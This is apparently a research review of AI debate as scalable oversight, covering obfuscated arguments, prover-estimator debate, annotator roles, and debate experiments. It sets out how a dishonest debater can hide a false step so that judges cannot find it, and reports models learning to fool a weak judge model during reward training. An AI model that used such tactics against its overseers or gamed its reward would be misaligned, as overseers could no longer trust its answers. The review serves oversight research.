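*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had all answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the debate problems themselves.

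Dishonest debaters at first dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano responded by making both sides write explicit claims and objections, and then choosing one disputed claim to examine in the next round. Dishonest debaters also made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano had a teammate explain the statement after seeing the debate only up to that point, so an explanation invented later was unlikely to match.

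Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to a rule that gives the best average score to honest probabilities. If the more accurate forecast simply won, training debaters to win would make them overconfident. For example, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% in 98% of cases.

None of these changes dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false step that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying. Going through every step seemed to be the only way to find the mistake.

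They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that nobody present can settle, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but the opponent can't say which without settling A. The debater can then defend each assertion the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. Each split doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false. After ten splits there are 1,024, and any particular one is 99.9% likely to be true. In a physics debate, the debater can do the equivalent by repeatedly choosing intermediate claims that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise have about an even chance of being true.

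An honest debater may be certain that F is false, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but its best reply is still "one of these steps must be wrong, but I don't know which". If the judge accepts this reply, dishonest debaters can use it against any long argument that is correct. If the judge rejects it, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. Checking a few steps at random won't help much, because every step of the honest argument will pass and so will almost every step of the dishonest one.

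The honest arguments in these experiments were often long too. Barnes and Christiano show two that had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. In one, the biggest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

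Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A quick test can show that such a number has prime factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a suitable number X and assert that there is no factor below X and none above it. An honest debater who could reliably say which assertion was false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater can explain that testing a number is far easier than factoring it. They could find no comparable way to expose the dishonest debater in the physics arguments.

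Part of the difficulty is how experts know things. A physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong because problems of that type never come out that way. That is good evidence for the physicist, but a layperson can't check it. An argument built from simpler principles may look nothing like the physicist's own reasons. An allergist's sense that a reply is dangerous could be hard to defend for the same reason. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from generalising over many examples, and debate is designed to check the first kind.

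These experiments provide good evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but much weaker evidence about how often such arguments would win. Barnes and Christiano give no win rates, their debates covered one subject, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Comparing two short chatbot replies rarely takes a thousand steps. The problem seems much more serious for code, long contracts and research, where debaters' help would also be most valuable.

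Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument in a debate only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the class of problems that debate could hope to settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the problems whose whole proof a debater could write down for a judge to check. Writing down the whole proof is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version that people could judge is far too long to produce. Breaking a question into parts and examining only some of them avoids the need to write everything down, but it also lets a dishonest debater hide the flaw.

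### An opponent who only gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's job. One debater, Alice, is the prover, who answers the question and breaks it into parts. The other, Bob, is the estimator, who never has to find a flaw. Bob only says how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
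2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that together support her answer. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the original question from the one Bob gave, Alice gains in proportion to the difference, provided that she called its direction correctly. If she called it wrongly, she loses.
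5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
6. At the end, a person judges one small claim, and the result takes the place of Bob's next estimate in the scoring.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when she finally catches Bob out.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can now say so and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Since Alice's answer needs all ten, he gives it no chance. To gain, Alice has to find a subclaim on which Bob's 90% is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. A debater who could say only that some step must be wrong, without knowing which,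 lost in Barnes and Christiano's debates but can win this one.

Bob could try the same thing against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob still says that one is false, Alice can catch him out by only 0.1 on any one of them. With a thousand subclaims, it would be 0.001. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on every single step, a requirement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

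probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

An argument that needs all of its thousand subclaims has a ρ of 1,000. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, would have to turn out wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are twelve studies or twelve hundred.

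The other main assumption is provability: an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that her argument might lead to. Irving explained in an online comment on the protocol that, without this assumption, someone could use a mathematical trick to rewrite a problem so that there always seemed to be plenty of independent evidence, and stability would hold automatically.

If both assumptions hold, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Even if they fail, Bob has a strategy that holds Alice's average to

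(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob does more computation. An Alice who often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. When a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which loses a correct answer but doesn't reward a false one. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could have a computer check those parts. The July 2026 revision of the work also corrects an error in the original theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

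Stability also determines how much training is needed. Suppose each conclusion rests on four subclaims and fails only if at least two of them do, so that ρ is 2. With five levels of subclaims, it takes on the order of 2⁵ = 32 debates to get a useful training signal. If the opponent challenged subclaims at random, it would take about 4⁵ = 1,024.

The result for Bob is less practical than it sounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his workload as comparable to Alice's, but their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Their proof also constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would still have to find him.

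The protocol also makes it harder to learn what annotators leave out. Bob answers with numbers and gives no reasons, so he would never tell the traveller about the expedited passport. Alice alone decides which subclaims come up, and the person at the end sees one small claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol lacks the argument and counterargument of the original proposal. It also works on average over many questions and doesn't ensure that a judge can tell who is right in any one debate. It could be a good way to train a model to answer correctly, but an annotator would learn much less from watching it than from watching an ordinary debate.

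Irving has since become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, records the exchange. It covered scalable oversight at length, but began with how hard it is to align AI systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky expected the task to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is much broader than the problem of obfuscated arguments, so a protocol that solved that problem would not settle it.

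Experiments have yet to show how often AI debaters would produce obfuscated arguments. In his earlier comment, Irving wrote that studies of scalable oversight since the original debates had been too underpowered to detect the problem, whether or not they used debate. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke such arguments. Until then, if honest debaters usually win in a study, it may only be because the questions were too simple to hide a flaw in.

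## The objection that models cannot speak for the annotators

Even a protocol that dealt with every obfuscated argument couldn't recover all of an annotator's judgment. Debaters can only guess at reasons that come from someone's own life, as with the annotator hospitalised by a shellfish allergy. Researchers have tested how well models reconstruct such reasons. But even a correct guess doesn't give the model the annotator's standing if the developer had a reason to consult that person in particular.

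### Why developers ask annotators at all

How much this objection matters depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which developers rarely spell out.

In the **extension** role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to the annotator. Coyne puts InstructGPT's annotators in this role because the OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators.

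In the **evidence** role, annotators know something the designers don't, whether a fact or what their community thinks. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which fits this role better.

In the authority role, an annotator's judgment counts because of who the annotator is, whether or not it is likely to be correct. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. A random or representative group might have it, acting as a "mini-legislature", if the company agrees to be bound by the group's decisions.

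| Role | Example from Coyne | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant expertise | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
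| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative group | Members differ, and need a fair way to decide |

Annotators often can't tell which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could refer to company policy, community standards or the annotator's own opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little. It would also be a problem for debaters, because their judge wouldn't be sure what the question is.

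### What a debate would do to each role

Coyne does not discuss debate, so we have to infer its effects from the roles. Debate looks most useful for extension, where much of what the annotator leaves out is in the designers' instructions. Models can read those instructions, so one debater can cite a rule the annotator forgot and the other can cite an exception to it. The designers can also judge a sample of cases themselves and check whether annotators agree with them more often after reading a debate. If a clever argument misleads annotators, the designers can overrule them.

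When annotators provide evidence about facts, a debate could make each of them more accurate but the group less accurate. If 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If all 11 read the same debate, and it raises each judge's accuracy to 70% but always persuades them all the same way, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Had they stayed independent at 70%, it would have been right about 92% of the time. Real annotators wouldn't always agree, but any error they share reduces the benefit of asking several people.

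There is good evidence that annotators lose some independence when they see a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident in most conditions and significantly shifted the labels they chose. Grading the model against these labels raised its measured performance, because its own suggestions had influenced them. A debate argues both sides, so it should push annotators toward one answer less than a suggestion does. But everyone who reads the same debate also misses whatever it leaves out.

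In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), a panel of seven language models judged whether computer programs were correct. On 291 programs, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before the models saw each other's verdicts and reasoning, and 95.2% of the time after one round of seeing them. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. At first, at least one model dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round the panel was unanimous on every remaining error.

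This is only an analogy for human annotators, who wouldn't normally see each other's votes. Asking the models to look again without peers reproduced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so most of that rise may have little to do with debate. Still, agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it. Developers could record each annotator's judgment first, then show different annotators different debates.

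Debate seems a poor fit when the developer wants to know what a community already thinks. A pollster who makes every respondent read a pamphlet first will learn what people think after reading it. If the question is whether people find a lyric offensive, the developer needs their unprompted reaction, which a debate may change.

Debate could strengthen or weaken the annotators' authority. Legislators hear arguments before they vote, and a debate could inform a panel of annotators in the same way. But legislators can also call their own witnesses, propose amendments and reject the question. An annotator who picks one of two answers after an exchange between a company's models can do none of this. The company trained both debaters, so its designers can influence the outcome through the arguments, even if they never tamper with the votes. The company could then present a decision as the public's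 when it was largely its own. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because the annotators' authority depends on their independence from the designers.

Model debaters may also fail to raise the range of views that the public holds. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyses 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to deliberate on policy. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but their starting positions were only about a third as diverse. Giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern. These agents weren't rewarded for beating each other, and opposed debaters might raise more positions. But a debate can seem thorough even when both models miss a position, so annotators with authority should at least be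 able to add their own arguments.

### Asking annotators about their own experience

Questions may bring out an annotator's own experience more easily than arguments do. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm. Before rating, 60 read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants, and a language model asked them up to five questions about their own connection to the themes. The model then turned each person's answers into a short first-person narrative, which that person could consult while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without any of these steps.

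The average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5 with the conversation and 2.78 without it. Agreement between annotators, already close to chance, fell further, so the conversation doesn't seem to have led everyone to the same reading. People who had it were more likely to justify their ratings from their own experience and less likely to rely on the literal text. The effects were larger among people recruited for *not* having direct experience of the topic, who often drew on another part of their lives that the recruiters hadn't asked about.

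People's backgrounds were especially likely to matter for these posts, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary data. Some of the effect may also come from spending longer on the topic, since the comparison group had no conversation. Even so, the study suggests that annotators have relevant experience that an ordinary task doesn't use, and that a single model can draw it out without arguing for a side.

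People's accounts of their own choices are not always reliable, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On a fifth of trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

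Some participants may have noticed the swaps but been too polite or hurried to object, as 40% showed some awareness of them. But a fluent justification is weak evidence of what caused a choice. When developers ask annotators for their reasons, the annotators will make up some of the answers on the spot.

### Annotations without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that many annotations express no settled preference. An annotation may instead be a non-attitude, which is survey researchers' term for an answer from someone with no real opinion, or a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They looked for both in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to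 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to confusion or inattention.

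PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. Most ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, they calculated a ratio for each annotator on each theme, such as self-harm:

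inconsistency = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected from the same number of their ratings chosen at random)

They averaged each annotator's ratios and split the annotators at the median. Then they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average.

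The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half voted. Together these make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to be the sum of the two. Removing only the inconsistent annotators would have changed about 11% of the labels.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of whether someone has a settled view, because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator might rate five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, exactly in order of severity. If their other ratings are equally spread out, the ratio will be about 1, the same as for random grouping. Someone who rates all five prompts 90 gets 0, the best possible score. The measure may therefore favour people who treat a whole topic as harmful, which could partly explain why the "consistent"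 annotators were stricter.

The repeated and reworded items are better evidence. They show that some annotations don't reflect a stable preference, but they can't show how common this is, because the 44 PRISM cases were all chosen for being inconsistent. Some disagreement is also systematic. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact.

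### Would a debate reveal a view or create one?

The answer probably differs between the two PRISM examples. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A debate would raise both points every time, and the rating might become more consistent because the annotator was weighing them together. The reply to "Hello" gives debaters almost nothing to discuss, but they would still have to argue. If one praised its warmth and the other called it a cliché, the annotator might form a firm opinion they didn't have before.

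More consistent ratings after a debate wouldn't show whether the debate had brought out a view the annotators already held or created a new one. Asking again weeks later might not either, because created views can last. Wu cites earlier research in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. A more informative test would be to hold several debates on the same question, with different debaters and speaking orders, and show each to a different random group. If the verdict depended mostly on which debate people read, the debates would be creating the view.

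One reply is that it may be fine for debate to create a view the annotator didn't already hold, just as jurors form their opinion of a defendant during the trial. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the target as what people would think after ideal reflection, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. By that standard, a view formed after hearing both sides may be a better target than a first reaction. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow that real but unsettled attitudes "may crystallize with deliberation".

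I find this reply fairly convincing for factual questions and for panels with authority, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what people already think. The reply also requires different fair debates to reach roughly the same conclusions. Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who says a human is not a rational being encased in "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing someone's biases may not uncover a definite set of preferences.

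Irving and Askell also concede that people and cultures will still disagree at reflective equilibrium. They want an AI system to recognise these disagreements, then either act in a way that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, although a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. A chatbot often has no neutral option either. Declining to say who won an election is itself a controversial choice, so Coyne would give that decision to annotators with authority.

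A debate with one judge hides this kind of disagreement, because it ends with a winner even when reasonable people would remain divided. Using several judges and recording their views before and after the debate would reveal more of it. If annotators are still split after hearing the same arguments, it becomes more likely that they disagree because of their values rather than missing facts. Training on the majority's verdict would then discard the minority's values, however good the debate was.

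## Does debate help when the judge can already see everything?

A debate can help a judge in two ways. Debaters can pass on evidence the judge can't see, which helps when the judge doesn't know a fact, such as how small an amount of shrimp is dangerous. They can also point out something the judge can see but has missed, such as the bogus exposure scale, which is on the annotator's screen all along.

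Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether debaters who reason better than the judge can help, but in 2018 AI systems were worse than people at most tasks. The researchers suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a stand-in for better reasoning. Most early experiments therefore tested whether debaters could pass on evidence.

### The digit game

Irving and colleagues' own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the digit, but the judge does not. One debater names the true digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six, and may only reveal pixels from the pen stroke. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random stroke pixels. It picks whichever of the two named digits fits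 the revealed pixels better.

Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

In these games the liar had to commit to one wrong digit before anyone revealed a pixel. But Irving and colleagues played each image against all nine wrong digits, and the honest debater got credit only for beating all nine. In a second version the liar made no commitment. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

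The commitment matters because it lets the honest debater know what to refute. Suppose the digit is a 4 and the liar has said 9. The honest debater can use all three of its pixels on places where a 4 and a 9 differ. If the liar hasn't committed, the same three pixels have to rule out nine digits, and the liar can start arguing for a 9 and switch to a 1 if that looks more promising. In the holiday debate, the rule that Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii prevents the same kind of switch.

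Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%.

The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because debaters could reveal only stroke pixels. An honest debater could otherwise have refuted an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. Debaters who may only quote from a text face the same difficulty, because they can't use a quotation to show that the text never mentions something.

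Everything the judge learns in this game comes from the debaters. The result is good evidence that opposed debaters can choose useful information for a judge who has none, but it doesn't show whether they could help a judge who could already see the whole digit.

### Two studies with the story on the screen

The first tests with human judges let them see the evidence. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. They hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

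The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. All of them could see the whole story. Some also saw the quotations from both sides, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Clicking a quotation scrolled the story to the right place and highlighted it. Parrish and colleagues reported the results separately by how they had picked the wrong answer:

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
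|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it in all three groups, by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. Everything in the quotations was already on the screen, so they helped by directing attention. They also cut the median judge's time from 69 seconds to 54.

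The writers could not answer each other, so this was barely a debate. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Replies might have exposed the misleading arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a counter-argument from each side. The 16 judges, the better half of a trial group of 32, saw the story and both sides' quotations and had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with both the opening arguments and the counter-arguments. The rest of the time they were wrong or declined to answer.

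None of these differences was statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments. The arguments weren't obviously bad, since reviewers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

With 16 judges, the second study could have missed a modest effect. A bigger limitation is that its comparison group had already seen evidence chosen by two opposed writers. Both studies therefore tested whether arguments add anything to such evidence, and found no sign that they do. In principle they can, because an argument can point out that something is missing from a story, which a quotation can't show. For example, one question asked whether an alien ship was delivering its passengers to its masters or to bounty hunters, and a strong point for the right answer was that the story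 never mentions bounty hunters.

### Hiding the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used harder questions from the same collection and hid the story from the judge. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue; each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

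Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Judges knew almost nothing before the debate, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. They gained about 24 points over chance from talking to one person who had read the story but lied half the time, and another 10 when that person had an opponent. So most of the improvement came from access to the story.

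Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story to the judge on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, and debates took fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story doesn't dispute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it.

They also examined the cases in which judges chose wrongly. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates the honest debater didn't use it well. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. These figures overlap because a debate could have several faults.

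AI debaters did no better than AI consultants in this study. With GPT-4 in both roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 gave the judge only about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It also lied unconvincingly, which left an opponent little to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% when it defended the right one. AI debaters soon improved. In a similar experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after AI debates and 60% unaided.

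### The same test with and without hidden evidence

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw with debates in which it couldn't. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using language models as debaters and judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge and had no article, so the judge and the debaters saw the same question and answers. The ninth used images that everyone could see.

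When Kenton and colleagues hid the article from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, which did no better with debate than alone. But every judge, even the weakest, did best when given the full article.

On tasks without an article, debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat the judge's unaided answers depended on which judge was used. The debaters were always copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

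| Judge | Compared with the debaters | Effect of debate on unaided accuracy, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped these two judges slightly or not at all. On the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on any type of task, so the judges apparently got little from the debaters' replies to each other.

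To see why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge didn't act on it. The other 12 came from a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Only one of the 12 debates depended on outside information that the judge couldn't check.

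These comparisons make consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultancy with the model defending the answer it believed. On the tasks without an article, the model was right 84% of the time. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but also more likely to reject its right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate with an opponent. Adding an opponent might still be worthwhile in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

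### Tools, and tests since 2025

A tool can also give debaters an advantage over the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) ran debates on 100 grade-school maths problems and gave a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a judge believes whatever the model says. On these problems, a strong model left to choose would defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the gullible judge would score above 90% while providing no oversight at all. They measured instead how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. With the scoring rule they used, this agent score difference works out as

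ASD = 2 × (a − b),

where a is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the model argues for it, and b is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that. A score of 2 means that only the truth ever persuades the judge, and 0 means that a lie works just as well.

The judge alone had an ASD of 1.235, compared with 1.37 to 1.42 for debate, depending on the format, and about 0.3 for consultancy. The average probability on the right answer is 1/2 + ASD/4, so the judge gave it about 81% alone, 84% to 86% after a debate, and under 60% after questioning a consultant. Debate gained 3 to 5 percentage points over the unaided judge, while Michael and colleagues' debates gained about 34 over a coin flip.

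The calculator probably contributed little to this gain. Only two of the five debater set-ups had one, and the researchers had asked for wrong answers based on conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting in the wrong order, which a calculator doesn't help detect. That makes the experiment closer to a test in which the judge can see everything. The experiment is also small, with only one judge model.

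The later tests in which the judge could see everything are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In another, it also saw a critique of up to 150 words by a copy of the solver that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

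Without the critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the known right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on those answers. The critic had no hidden evidence, so a sufficiently careful judge could have worked out everything it said from the problem and the solution.

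Results still vary between models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested code and logic problems where the judge could see everything, and found that debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Both 2026 experiments used newer models than the 2024 study, and tasks where an error, once found, is often easy to confirm. A judge can redo a line of algebra or trace a program on one input, but it is much harder to confirm that a reply is too reassuring.

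### What this means for an annotator

An annotator comparing two short replies is like the judge who had the article in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, because everything the replies contain is already on the screen. The large gains in the hidden-evidence experiments are over a judge without the evidence. Such a judge is almost certain to benefit from a few genuine quotations, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give this as a reason why the unaided judge is a weak baseline when evidence is hidden. For the annotator, the useful comparison is between reading the material with and without a debate. Kenton and colleagues did not test a judge with both the article and a debate. Parrish and colleagues came closest to doing so, and the quotations were the part that helped their judges.

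Even so, "on the screen" can mean very little. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the whole story in front of them and 90 seconds to search it, so most of it was in effect hidden. The same is true of several real annotation tasks:

- **Long documents.** An annotator who rates a summary of a 100-page report would have to read the report to notice what the summary leaves out. Irving and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they proposed letting debaters reveal small parts of a question or answer too large to show a person.
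- **Large code bases.** A change to a program may look correct and still break something in a file the annotator has never opened. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper also mentions the records that coding agents leave of their work, which can be too long for anyone to review in full.
- **Specialist knowledge.** A layperson can read every word of a reply about drug doses without being able to tell whether the dose is safe.

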